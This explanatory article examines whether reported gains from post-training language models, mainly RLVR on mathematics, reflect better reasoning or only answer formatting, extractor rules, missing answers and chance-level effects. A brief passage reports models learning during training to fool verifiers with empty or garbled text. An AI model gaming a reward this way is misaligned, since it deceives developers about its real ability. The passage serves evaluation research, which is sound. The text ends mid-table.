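# Answer format or better reasoning: how to check claims that post-training gains transfer to other domains

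## What a transfer claim says, and how a score can rise without better answers

Post-training is any training that a language model receives after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers post-train a model by showing it example answers or by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Much of this work uses mathematics, because a program can check a final number. Models trained this way often score higher on tests in subjects the training did not cover, such as law, medicine or general science. Researchers commonly take the rise as a sign that the model now reasons better in general, and this interpretation is called a transfer claim.

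A claim that post-training gains transfer to other domains can be right. But a benchmark score also depends on the prompt, the limit on output length and the program that searches the model's text for an answer. Training can raise the score by making the model's text fit this setup better, without improving the answers.

### From base model to trained model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" for the model that pretraining produces. In studies of post-training, "base model" instead means the model before the training under study, and "trained model" means the model after it.

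*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference on one prompt. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to Florida's governor, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the post-trained model's output looks like a reply.

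Lambert sorts post-training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR under that name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The language model writes several solutions to a problem, the program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the successful solutions. Developers may repeat this hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems.

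The program has to find the answer before it can check it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short example of code that does this. The code first looks for an answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, the usual convention in mathematics training. If there isn't one, it looks for "final answer" or "answer" followed by a colon or an equals sign. If it finds neither, the reward for correctness is zero. A separate format reward adds 0.3 for any answer the code can find, right or wrong, and 0.2 if the text contains "Step" or "Therefore".

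Under these rules, a solution that ends with "The correct answer is 42" gets no reward for correctness even when 42 is right, because no colon follows "answer". A wrong number in a box gets 0.3. This is a teaching example and real training code varies, but RLVR generally creates the same incentive, because a correct answer raises the reward only when the program can recognize it as correct.

### How a transfer claim is built

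An in-domain benchmark tests the subjects that the post-training data and rewards covered, while an out-of-domain benchmark tests other subjects. For a model trained on mathematics, a common out-of-domain choice is MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this benchmark, which was assembled from practice exams and similar material. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, including US history, law and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, the chance level. MMLU is still partly in-domain for a mathematics-trained model, because its subjects include elementary and college mathematics.

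*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) states the question behind such tests, which is whether mathematics training develops general reasoning or only raises scores on mathematics benchmarks. The usual way to answer it is to subtract a model's score before training from its score after training.

reported gain = accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the base model

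Both accuracies come from an evaluation harness, the software that prompts a model, collects its outputs and scores them. A typical transfer claim concerns SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of openly released models trained by RLVR on mathematics. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), its developers published MMLU accuracies of 38.6% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 47.0% for the trained model, and interpreted gains of this kind as generalization.

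*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same kind of argument for a different kind of training, in which a judge model scores answers against a rubric. Accuracy on GPQA Main, a set of hard four-option science questions, rose from 25.22% to 33.93%. The paper finds this more consistent with transferable reasoning than with recall, since none of the test questions came from the training documents. That rules out memory but not several other explanations. The starting score is also suspect because guessing would give about 25%.

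### One answer, from text to score

A harness can score a multiple-choice test from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, without reading any written answer. Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU this way, taking whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as its answer. Most evaluations of reasoning models now let the model write out its working first, so the harness needs an extractor, which finds the final answer in the generated text.

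Lyu traces one question through this process. It comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of 2,590 grade-school science questions. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues selected these questions for *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) because two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, both got them wrong. The question asks whether Anna's average speed when she ran 100 metres was 2, 5, 20 or 25 metres per second. The correct option is B, 5 metres per second. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model from SimpleRL-Zoo ends by giving the average speed as `\boxed{B}`.

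Suppose the extractor reads only boxed answers. It finds no box in the base model's text and returns nothing, so the harness marks the question wrong. It finds a boxed B in the trained model's text. B matches the key, so the harness marks the question right. The reported gain on this question is 1 − 0 = 1, even though both models gave the same answer.

Lyu then applies a fixed extractor, which uses the same program for both models and finds a stated answer anywhere in the output. It returns B both times, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain is 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The 20.8-point difference is the format gain. The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain, here 68%. Other researchers make the same comparison between a strict scorer, which counts an answer only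 in the requested format, and a lenient one, which also accepts it elsewhere in the text.

### Where a gain can come from

A reported gain can have at least six sources, and several can contribute to the same number.

- The trained model gives more correct answers.
- It gives the same answers but writes more of them where the extractor searches.
- It states a final answer to questions on which the base model never committed to one.
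- It finishes within the token limit, the cap on output length, while the base model runs on until the harness cuts it off.
- The prompt suits the trained model and handicaps the base model.
- The test is small, and luck favoured the trained model.

Some score gains do come from better reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted the errors that models made on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One model was trained on chat prompts and never saw a reference answer. It made reasoning errors on 20.0% of the problems, down from 26.6% for the base model. Answers that were correctly reasoned but misformatted fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. Better reasoning therefore accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.6-point rise in the score. Better formatting could add little here because the base model already wrote nearly all its answers in the expected form.

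Lyu's pilot, which had a very different result, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on 500 MMLU questions, using a prompt that asked for a boxed letter. A fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's (the extraction rate). Among those outputs, 55.8% and 56.7% of the answers were correct (the conditional accuracy). Multiplying the two rates gives overall accuracies of about 30.6% and 43.0%. Nearly all of this 12.4-point gain comes from the trained model stating an answer more often. The conditional accuracies show only roughly that the models were equally good, because they rest on different sets of questions. A fixed extractor removes the effect of moved answers, but not the effect of stating an answer more often.

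The token limit can make a comparison meaningless. In Lyu's runs, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on 98.7% of questions, which left almost no complete responses to score.

Prompts matter because models learn answer formats from their training data. Lambert points to two popular mathematics datasets, NuminaMath, which puts its answers in boxes, and MetaMath, which puts them after "The answer is:". Strong models can handle several formats but generally do best with one, so a harness that asks for a single format may favour models trained on it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that changing the prompt template or dataset version shifts accuracy by several points. They consider reasoning gains from RLVR provisional until evaluators control for these factors.

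A score can also rise by luck. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of post-trained models with the same setup. The choice of questions adds further variation. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, it alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points.

### Three claims that share one number

People who report a gain often run together three claims about what the training did.

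The weakest claim is better format compliance, meaning that the model more often puts an answer where the harness or the user requires it. A stronger claim is that the model uses an ability it already had more reliably, so that it now reaches the right answer on most attempts instead of some. The strongest claim is that the model has acquired reasoning that the base model lacked, and solves problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

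A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish the second claim from the third. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts and training raises this to 90%. That is a large gain on a single attempt, but even before training, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed was 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of sampled answers, and use it to measure what a base model can solve with more tries.

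*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) contains both patterns. It describes training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems without their answers, then testing it on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. One method, TTRL, raised pass@1 well above the base model's but left pass@4 slightly lower, at 73.9% against 74.5%, which looks like a gain in reliability. Another method, Evol-RL, raised pass@4 to 78.5%, which is harder to explain by reliability alone. Even this does not establish new reasoning, because four attempts are few and a base model's pass@4 will also be low if the extractor misses its correct answers.

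Other studies are split in the same way. Tu and colleagues describe some where base models narrow or close the gap when given as many attempts as the trained model, and others where long training produces solutions that sampling the base model does not find.

Format compliance is still useful. If someone's software reads only the letter in a box, it will miss a correct answer given three sentences earlier, so the trained model in the ARC example is better for that person. People who ask a question once also benefit from reliability, even if the base model might have found the answer within ten attempts. But putting an answer in the right place isn't evidence of better reasoning. The base model had already worked out that Anna's speed was 5 metres per second, and the trained model's output gave the same speed.

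Whether a gain comes from better reasoning or from answer format determines what a training method is useful for. Programs can check answers in mathematics far more easily than in law or medicine. If mathematics training improves reasoning in every field, developers can make progress in law and medicine without building checkers for them. But if the model has only learned to put its answer letter in a box, it is no better at law, and a more tolerant answer extractor would have produced the same gain without the training.

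Forecasts also depend on the kind of gain. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025, capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Anyone extrapolating that trend needs to know which kind of gain would continue if developers spent ten times as much. Format gains stop once the extractor finds every answer. Reliability gains stop roughly at the limit of what the base model can already solve, so a forecast would then depend mainly on pretraining. Gains from new reasoning have no obvious limit.

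Lambert has argued for something close to the reliability view, which he calls elicitation: post-training draws out abilities that the base model already has. But he expects this to hold only for lighter training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR popular, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Developers have greatly increased post-training compute since RLVR was named. Finding that a lightly trained model of seven billion parameters gained mostly format or reliability may therefore be weak evidence about a frontier model.

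## How extractors read answers, and how the choice changes the gain

A harness can score a multiple-choice question by likelihood or by extracting an answer from generated text, and only the second method can produce a format gain. Under likelihood scoring, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-3, the harness takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so there is always an answer and no extractor is needed. With generated text, an extractor has to find the answer, so training can raise the score just by moving the answer to where the extractor looks.

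You can't tell from a benchmark's name which method a harness uses. The lm-evaluation-harness package, which runs Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, uses both. Its default MMLU task compares the likelihoods of the four options, as Lyu found from its code, and a variant that reads generated text runs only if the user selects it by name. In its default MMLU-Pro task, the model writes text and the harness extracts the answer. When someone runs both defaults on a base model and its trained successor, only the MMLU-Pro gain can include a format gain. If only the MMLU-Pro gain is large, the cause may be format, or training may have improved the model's written working, which it can't produce under likelihood scoring.

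This is also why likelihood scoring is a poor way to avoid the problem. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) objects that scoring the first token ignores the model's reasoning and so may miss the answer the model would have reached. For a model trained to reason at length, this could hide much of the gain from training.

In practice most developers score text that the model generates. Lyu checked the papers and evaluation code of 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results, treating all the numbers that a release produced by the same method as one result. Thirteen of the 17 came from generated text. One, the headline MMLU score of Tülu 3, came from likelihoods, although the GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores in the same paper came from generated text. For the other three, the method is not given in either the paper or the code. Lyu did not pick the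 18 releases by a stated rule, so the count is only a rough guide to the field. It also does not measure the size of any format gain in these results.

The extractor used to produce a result may be unknown even when the result clearly comes from generated text. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper describes its evaluation script as built on code from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models. But the paper's repository contains no script for MMLU, the benchmark used to support its transfer claim.

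### What each extractor looks for

For the rescoring study, Lyu copied nine extractors from six public repositories, some from evaluation harnesses and others from training code. The table gives their rules. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor has two rows because its rules depend on the benchmark. The last five rows apply only to free-form answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems whose reference solutions put the final number after four hash marks.

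| Extractor | What it reads | What it returns when nothing matches |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last `\boxed{}` | nothing |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last `\boxed{}` | the whole response |
| Qwen2.5-Math, on MMLU | a lone letter from A to E: the first one after the last "answer is" or "choice is", otherwise the last one in the response | the response's own text if the key is A to E, otherwise an empty string |
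| Qwen2.5-Math, on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro | the last `\boxed{}`, then "the answer is", then the last number; if the key is A to E and this gives no such letter, the MMLU rule | the same |
| simple-evals, multiple choice | the first "Answer: X", with X from A to D | nothing |
| simple-evals, mathematics | the rest of the line after the first "Answer:" | nothing |
| lm-evaluation-harness, GSM8K strict | the first number after "####" | the string "[invalid]" |
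| lm-evaluation-harness, GSM8K flexible | the last number anywhere | "[invalid]", or stray punctuation |
| verl, GSM8K strict | the first number after "####" | nothing |
| verl, GSM8K flexible | the last number anywhere | nothing, or a full stop |

The differences in the right-hand column can change scores. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project that trains models by RLVR, uses the same search as the MATH code but returns the entire response when there is no box. This does no harm in the project's own training code, because that code passes on only a box inside a pair of answer tags. Lyu applied the function to whole responses, and it returned a long stretch of text for 79% of the base models' out-of-domain multiple-choice outputs and 50% of the trained models'.

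After extraction, the score depends on how the harness compares the returned string with the key. Lyu's scoring uses only the first character, which works for "B" and "B) 5 m/s". But when the extractor returns a whole response that opens with "Answer", the model gets credit whenever A is correct. By the same rule, "Because" counts as option B and "Consider" as option C. Accidental matches like these gave the base models credit on 7.0% of their outputs and the trained models credit on 4.6%, which made the gain look smaller. When Lyu required an exact match instead, the MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero extractors agreed on every item.

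Qwen2.5-Math's extractor is the most elaborate, and part of it sits outside the extraction function. On ARC-Challenge, the function applies its rules for free-form mathematics. In the base model's sentence from the earlier example, "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.", it finds no box, and the word "correct" prevents a match for "the answer is", so it falls back on the last number and returns 5. If the result isn't a letter, as here, the evaluation loop searches the response again by the MMLU rule, which takes the first lone letter after "answer is", and gets B. Lyu calls this second search the letter step.

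The letter step recovers many answers, but it can also record one the model never gave. The rule ignores case, so the English article "a" counts as option A if there is no clearer letter. MMLU-Pro's own evaluation code carries a similar risk. As *ABCD* (2026) describes it, the code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, and if its early searches fail, it accepts a lone letter from that range elsewhere in the response. That includes the pronoun "I", so a model that ends with "I am not sure" may appear to have chosen option I. Most of the models in *ABCD* matched a close copy of the first search pattern in over 95% of their outputs, so the fallback hardly matters for them. Two DeepSeek models matched it in only about 70 to 80%.

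The two GSM8K rules show the usual trade-off between missing an answer and picking the wrong number. Suppose a response ends "She pays 18 dollars for 12 days" and the correct answer is 18. The strict rule finds no hash marks and returns nothing, while the flexible rule returns the last number, 12. Both mark the correct answer wrong, though the flexible rule would have worked if the sentence had ended with the answer, which is more common.

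A more permissive extraction rule doesn't always give a higher score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) generated answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once with Qwen3-8B, then applied three extractors to the same text. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and the strict hash-mark rule gave 87.87%. A loose pattern that looked for answer phrases and equals signs gave only 54.59%, probably because equals signs occur throughout the working of a mathematics problem.

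The gap is larger on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It comes with three extraction rules, and its developers do not say which is official. On one model's stored outputs, accuracy was 0.3% when the whole response had to equal the correct letter and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with it. According to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the model often wrote the correct letter first.

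### One set of outputs, four gains

The differences so far are in a single model's score. A gain is the difference between two models' scores, so an extractor's errors might cancel out. Lyu tested this on the 500 ARC-Challenge questions from the earlier example, keeping the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor fixed while changing the extractor. The middle columns of this table show what each extractor returns for the question about Anna's speed, where both models chose B.

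| Extractor | Base model, answer in a sentence | Trained model, answer in a box | Gain over 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | nothing | B | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the whole response | B | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | B | B | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | nothing | nothing | −1.8 |

The faults don't cancel out. A researcher would report a very large transfer gain with either of the first two extractors, but none with Qwen2.5-Math's.

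The simple-evals result deserves the least weight. OpenAI wrote that extractor for a prompt with an instruction to write a line beginning "Answer:", and neither of Lyu's prompts includes that instruction. The trained models put their answers in boxes, so the extractor gave them exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 out-of-domain comparisons where the outputs were otherwise readable. An audit should look for the mistake of pairing an extractor with another harness's prompt, but this result isn't evidence against simple-evals as OpenAI uses it.

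Of the other figures, +1.0 is probably closest to the truth. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor scored the base model at 87.0%, while Lyu's fixed extractor, which accepts only a few explicit ways of stating an answer, scored it at 78.4%. The difference comes from 43 outputs. In most of them the base model had written out the correct option on its own line, and in many it had also typed the box command without its backslash. When Lyu used language models as independent readers on a sample of 80 questions, both models scored 90.0%. The sample is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but the result suggests that the fixed extractor's 9.8-point gain was too high and that the format share on these outputs was well above 68%. With Qwen2.5-Math's extractor as the reference, the share would be about 97%.

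That reading also depends on running the extractor exactly as its repository does. The letter step is fourteen lines in the evaluation loop, so someone who copies only the extraction function will leave it out. Without those lines, the gain on the same outputs is 12.8 points instead of 1.0.

The choice of extractor also changes the gain on benchmarks other than ARC-Challenge. Lyu compared extractors on 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, and for each one subtracted the smallest gain under any harness extractor from the largest. The median difference was 15.1 points, a quarter of the combinations had a difference of at least 33 points, and the largest difference was 78.8 points. Without the simple-evals extractors, the median was 9.6 points, still more than the 8.4-point MMLU gain that SimpleRL-Zoo reports for Qwen2.5-7B.

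The choice of extractor can also turn a gain into a loss. On MMLU, when the prompt asked for a boxed letter, the SimpleRL-Zoo successor to Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 31.8 points higher than the original model under the box-only rule but 12.2 points lower under Qwen2.5-Math's rule.

A small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B shows that the gain an extractor measures can mean little when it finds few answers. Neither model wrote a readable box even when asked to, so the MATH extractor read no answers from either and measured a gain of exactly zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor measured a gain of 5 points, but only because it tends to return whole responses. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor measured a loss of 16 points, and the simple-evals extractor a loss of 19. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%. The pilot had only 100 questions,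 and these two rates come from different subsets of them, but none of these results shows that the trained model had become worse at answering.

The base model's extraction rate, which anyone can measure before training starts, can help show whether a later gain might come from answer format. On Qwen2.5-7B's out-of-domain multiple-choice outputs, simple-evals' extractor returned an option letter 5.7% of the time, MATH's 29.0% and Qwen2.5-Math's 88.1%. Changing the extractor moved this rate by a median of about 67 points, while changing the base model moved it by about 31. If the rate is 29%, almost any training that teaches the model to box its answers will look like progress.

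### Why the errors do not cancel

The arithmetic behind these results is short. Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of questions that the base and trained models really answer correctly. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of those correct answers that the extractor recognizes. If the extractor never gives credit by accident, the measured accuracies are a₀r₀ and a₁r₁, and

measured gain = a₁r₁ − a₀r₀ = r₁(a₁ − a₀) + a₀(r₁ − r₀).

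The first term is the real gain, reduced somewhat by correct answers that the extractor misses. The second is nonzero whenever the extractor recognizes a larger share of one model's correct answers than of the other's. Suppose both models are right on 60% of questions, and the extractor recognizes 70% of the base model's correct answers and 95% of the trained model's. The real gain is zero, but the measured gain is 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.15, or 15 points.

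A transfer claim needs an extractor that treats both models alike, and average accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, provide the broadest evidence that extractors can treat related models very differently. They asked 36 post-trained models to finish each response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then scored the outputs with pattern-matching rules. For comparison, they had a large language model judge every answer. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 97.5% of 3,212 annotations.

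On multiple-choice tests, the rules lowered Llama-3 8B's score by 23.3 points and Llama-3 70B's by only 1.1, so subtracting one score from the other would overstate the larger model's advantage by about 22 points. In the Qwen-3 family, the 4B model lost 3.2 points and the 32B model lost 23.8, so the same subtraction would understate the larger model's advantage. These comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they can't be used to estimate the error in a transfer claim, which compares a model before and after post-training. But they show that two models from the same family, given the same prompt, can lose different amounts.

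The study also separates locating the answer, which the extractor does, from matching it with the key, which the harness does next. Scores can be wrong even when the extraction rate is high. Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points on mathematics because the rules could not find its answers. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B followed the requested format almost perfectly, and the rules found an answer in nearly all of its outputs. Nearly all of its loss came from matching, because the text after "Final answer:" was not exactly what the rule expected.

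Errors of this kind can also hide part of a real gain. In Lyu's tests on mathematics, the training domain, both kinds of model already boxed nearly all their answers, but the flexible GSM8K rules ignored the boxes and took the last number anywhere in the response. On the comparisons with a clear gain, the average gain was 9.1 points under the lm-evaluation-harness version of these rules, compared with 11.9 under the fixed extractor. Under the verl version it was 7.3, compared with 9.9.

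### Language models as extractors

Fixed patterns miss many answers, so another option is to have a language model read the response. The xFinder project fine-tuned small models to do this. Each model receives the question, the response and the possible answers, but not the answer key. It returns the answer that the response gives, or states that there is none.

On a test set of unfamiliar tasks, Yu and colleagues found that the smallest xFinder model correctly extracted the answer from 93.4% of responses and an 8B version from 95.2%. The best set of pattern-matching rules did so for 74.4%, and the lm-evaluation-harness rules for 67.8%, down from 81.1% on an easier test set whose prompts had told the models how to phrase the answer. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without special training for extraction, was correct on 69.6% of responses, fewer than the best rules.

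Yu and colleagues also measured how often the final verdict of right or wrong was correct, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. The best rules gave the correct verdict 88.7% of the time, and the 8B xFinder model 97.6%. Verdicts are more accurate than extractions because a wrong answer is still marked wrong when the extractor misses it. The same rate of missed answers therefore lowers an accurate model's score more than an inaccurate one's.

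xFinder's remaining errors may not be random. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readers on multiple-choice questions. They found that pattern matching often underestimates models, as other studies had, but also that model-based extractors make systematic mistakes. One is a tendency to solve the question instead of reporting the response's answer. An extractor with that habit can supply a correct answer that the response never gave. In a transfer comparison this would tend to help whichever model more often fails to commit to an answer, usually the base model, and so hide a real improvement.

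Careful instructions may reduce the problem. Lyu told the independent readers not to solve the question, to report the last answer if a response changed its answer, and to report none if it did not settle on an option. The readers did not see the answer key or which model had written the response. The first two readers, both Claude models, agreed on 98.2% of 2,719 responses, and a third Claude model decided the rest. But models from one developer may make the same mistakes, and no person has checked their readings.

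*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, also reports good results for a model-based extractor. GPT-4o reviewed 100 sampled extractions and flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person then checked those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case, which gives an accuracy of 98 to 99%. In the clear error, a model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version. The person checked only 15 of the 100 cases, so the estimate depends heavily on GPT-4o not having missed errors in the other 85.

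The choice of model matters at least as much as the decision to use one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several automatic judges, which decide directly whether a response matches the reference answer. On MMLU, pattern matching agreed with their reference labels 88.1% of the time. Qwen-3 14B agreed 98.6% of the time, but the 0.6B model from the same family agreed only 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. JudgeLM-33B, a much larger model built for judging, reached 66.6%. Their own small classifier reached 98.5%, but they trained it on about a million labels from the same model that supplied the reference labels, so the figure may partly reflect shared errors.

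For checking a transfer claim, a good model-based extractor is usually better than a box-only rule, but an error rate of 2 to 5% still matters when the gain is 4 points. An auditor needs a separate error rate for each of the two models, measured on a sample of outputs that someone has read.

### Checking whether two answers are equal

For multiple-choice questions, a harness extracts a letter, but for free-form mathematics it must also check whether the extracted expression is equivalent to the answer key. Programs called verifiers do this, both in evaluation and to supply the reward in RLVR.

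*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and just 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder datasets. A rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. Outside mathematics, on a set of general science questions, the verifiers accepted less than 60% of the correct answers.

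The verifiers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. This makes the measured gain smaller than the true gain. Suppose training raises true accuracy from 70% to 80%, while the share of correct answers that the verifier recognizes falls from 97% to 92%. The measured scores are 67.9% and 73.6%, so a 10-point gain is measured as 5.7 points.

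Huang and colleagues then added a language model that rechecked only the answers that the rules had rejected. The combined verifier recognized about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with each verifier, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3% with the combined verifier and 55.0% with the rules alone.

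Training also exposed a weakness in verifiers that tests on stored answers had missed. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6%. During training, the model found text patterns that such verifiers accept regardless of the answer. In separate tests, even empty characters and garbled text fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Verifiers that output only a verdict were much harder to fool.

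When the same kind of judge supplies both the training reward and the evaluation score, the trained model has had thousands of chances to learn what the judge accepts, which the base model never had. Scoring both models with an unrelated judge, or having people score a sample of outputs from each, would reveal any resulting advantage.

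## Chance level, missing answers and outputs cut off by the token limit

Any answer extractor will find no answer in some outputs, and most harnesses mark those questions wrong. On a multiple-choice test, this can push a score below chance, because even random guesses are sometimes right if the harness can extract them. Training that only makes more answers extractable can therefore raise the score, and the gain can be mistaken for learning.

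### Guessing, and why the usual correction fails

A model that picks at random among m options is right 1/m of the time. That gives a chance level of 50% on a yes/no test, 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/m.

Solving for s gives the standard correction for guessing:

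s = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

With four options, an accuracy of 55% gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40, which suggests the model knows 40% of the answers. This estimate is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which the formula counts as knowing a third of the answer. But the formula allows a rough comparison between tests with different numbers of options.

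The correction assumes that the harness finds every answer. Let q be the extraction rate, and suppose that answers go missing equally often whether or not the model knows them. The model's accuracy where the harness finds an answer is still s + (1 − s)/m. The remaining outputs, a share 1 − q, add nothing to the score. So

accuracy = q[s + (1 − s)/m].

The table shows what happens when training raises q from 0.4 to 1.0 and teaches the model nothing.

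| Test | Chance level | Score of a model that knows nothing | Score of a model that knows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 20% → 50% | 28% → 70% |
| Four options | 25% | 10% → 25% | 22% → 55% |
| Ten options | 10% | 4% → 10% | 18.4% → 46% |

On four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer gains 15 points, while one that solves 40% of the questions and guesses the rest gains 33. A capable base model can therefore show the largest false gain if it puts its answers where the grader misses them.

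Correcting for guessing makes this worse. With the correction formula, the first model's estimated knowledge, based on the four-option scores, rises from −20% before training to 0% after. The second model's rises from −4% to 40%, although its actual knowledge was 40% both before and after training.

The correction for guessing should be applied to conditional accuracy, which is overall accuracy divided by the extraction rate. In Lyu's MMLU pilot, conditional accuracy was 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained model. After correction, the estimated share of questions answered correctly without guessing is about 41% and 42%. Correcting the overall accuracies of 30.6% and 43.0% instead would give 7% and 24%, so this share would appear to have tripled.

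This remedy works only if missing answers are unrelated to what the model knows. If a model omits answers more often on hard questions, its conditional accuracy will be too high. Lyu provides some evidence on this by using language models as independent readers. In sampled responses where the fixed extractor found nothing, the readers found an answer in 66% of the base models' responses and 76% of the trained models'. About 59% and 69% of those answers were correct, compared with 63 to 64% of the answers the extractor had found, so the overlooked answers were about as good as the others. The remaining responses gave no definite answer, and we can't tell from them what the model would have chosen.

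### Scores below chance

If a model does at least as well as guessing on the outputs where the harness finds an answer, its accuracy on a test with m options is at least q/m, where q is the extraction rate. The extraction rate is therefore at most m times the accuracy. For example, a base score of 10% on a four-option test means the harness found answers in at most 40% of the outputs. Readers can calculate this ceiling from a published table without seeing the outputs, and some published base scores are low enough for it to matter.

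A score below chance can signal missing answers, but a score above chance does not rule them out. The base model in the MMLU pilot scored above chance even though the extractor found no answer in nearly half of its outputs. A model that would answer most questions correctly can lose many answers before its score drops below the 25% chance level.

The simple-evals extractor gave many trained models a score of exactly zero, which is as far below chance as a score can be. The probability of getting all 500 four-option questions wrong by random guessing is about 1 in 10⁶², so a zero on a test of this size almost always means that the harness is parsing the outputs incorrectly.

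A score slightly below chance may be due to bad luck. For 500 four-option questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75/500), or 1.9 points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 21% and 29%. A guesser could easily score 22% but would almost never score 10%. With only 30 questions, the standard error is 7.9 points, and about one guesser in 27 would score 10% or less.

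A model can also score below chance by systematically choosing wrong options. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight recent models on whether a chain of citations connects one scientific paper to another. The references needed to trace the chain were scattered through a prompt of up to 200,000 tokens. In the multiple-choice version, exactly one of four papers was connected to the starting paper. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 68 of 100 questions correctly and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 72.

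Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers could be reached, which was never correct. The scores fell to 14% and 15%, below the new chance level of 20%, and missing answers did not contribute to these low scores. Luna chose the new option 85 times and was right on 14 of the other 15 questions. Qwen chose it 84 times and was right on 15 of the other 16. Either score alone could have come from random guessing on 100 questions, but these choices show that the models were not guessing.

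A test's design can also push scores below chance. ARC-Challenge contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, so a model that relied on the same word associations as those programs could do worse than guessing.

To find the cause of a low score, an auditor can count how often each model chose each option and how often the harness found no answer. Missing answers will raise the no-answer count, while a preference for a wrong option will raise that option's count.

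### Models that always give the same answer

A model can score close to chance without answering at random. The yes/no questions in *GraphNIAH* show this, because they get harder as the chain of citations gets longer. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's results by the number of papers in the chain, with 28 to 43 questions in each row.

| Papers in the chain | Correct when the answer was yes | Correct when the answer was no | Overall |
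|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| 8 | 7% | 93% | 50% |
| 16 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 32 | 0% | 100% | 51% |

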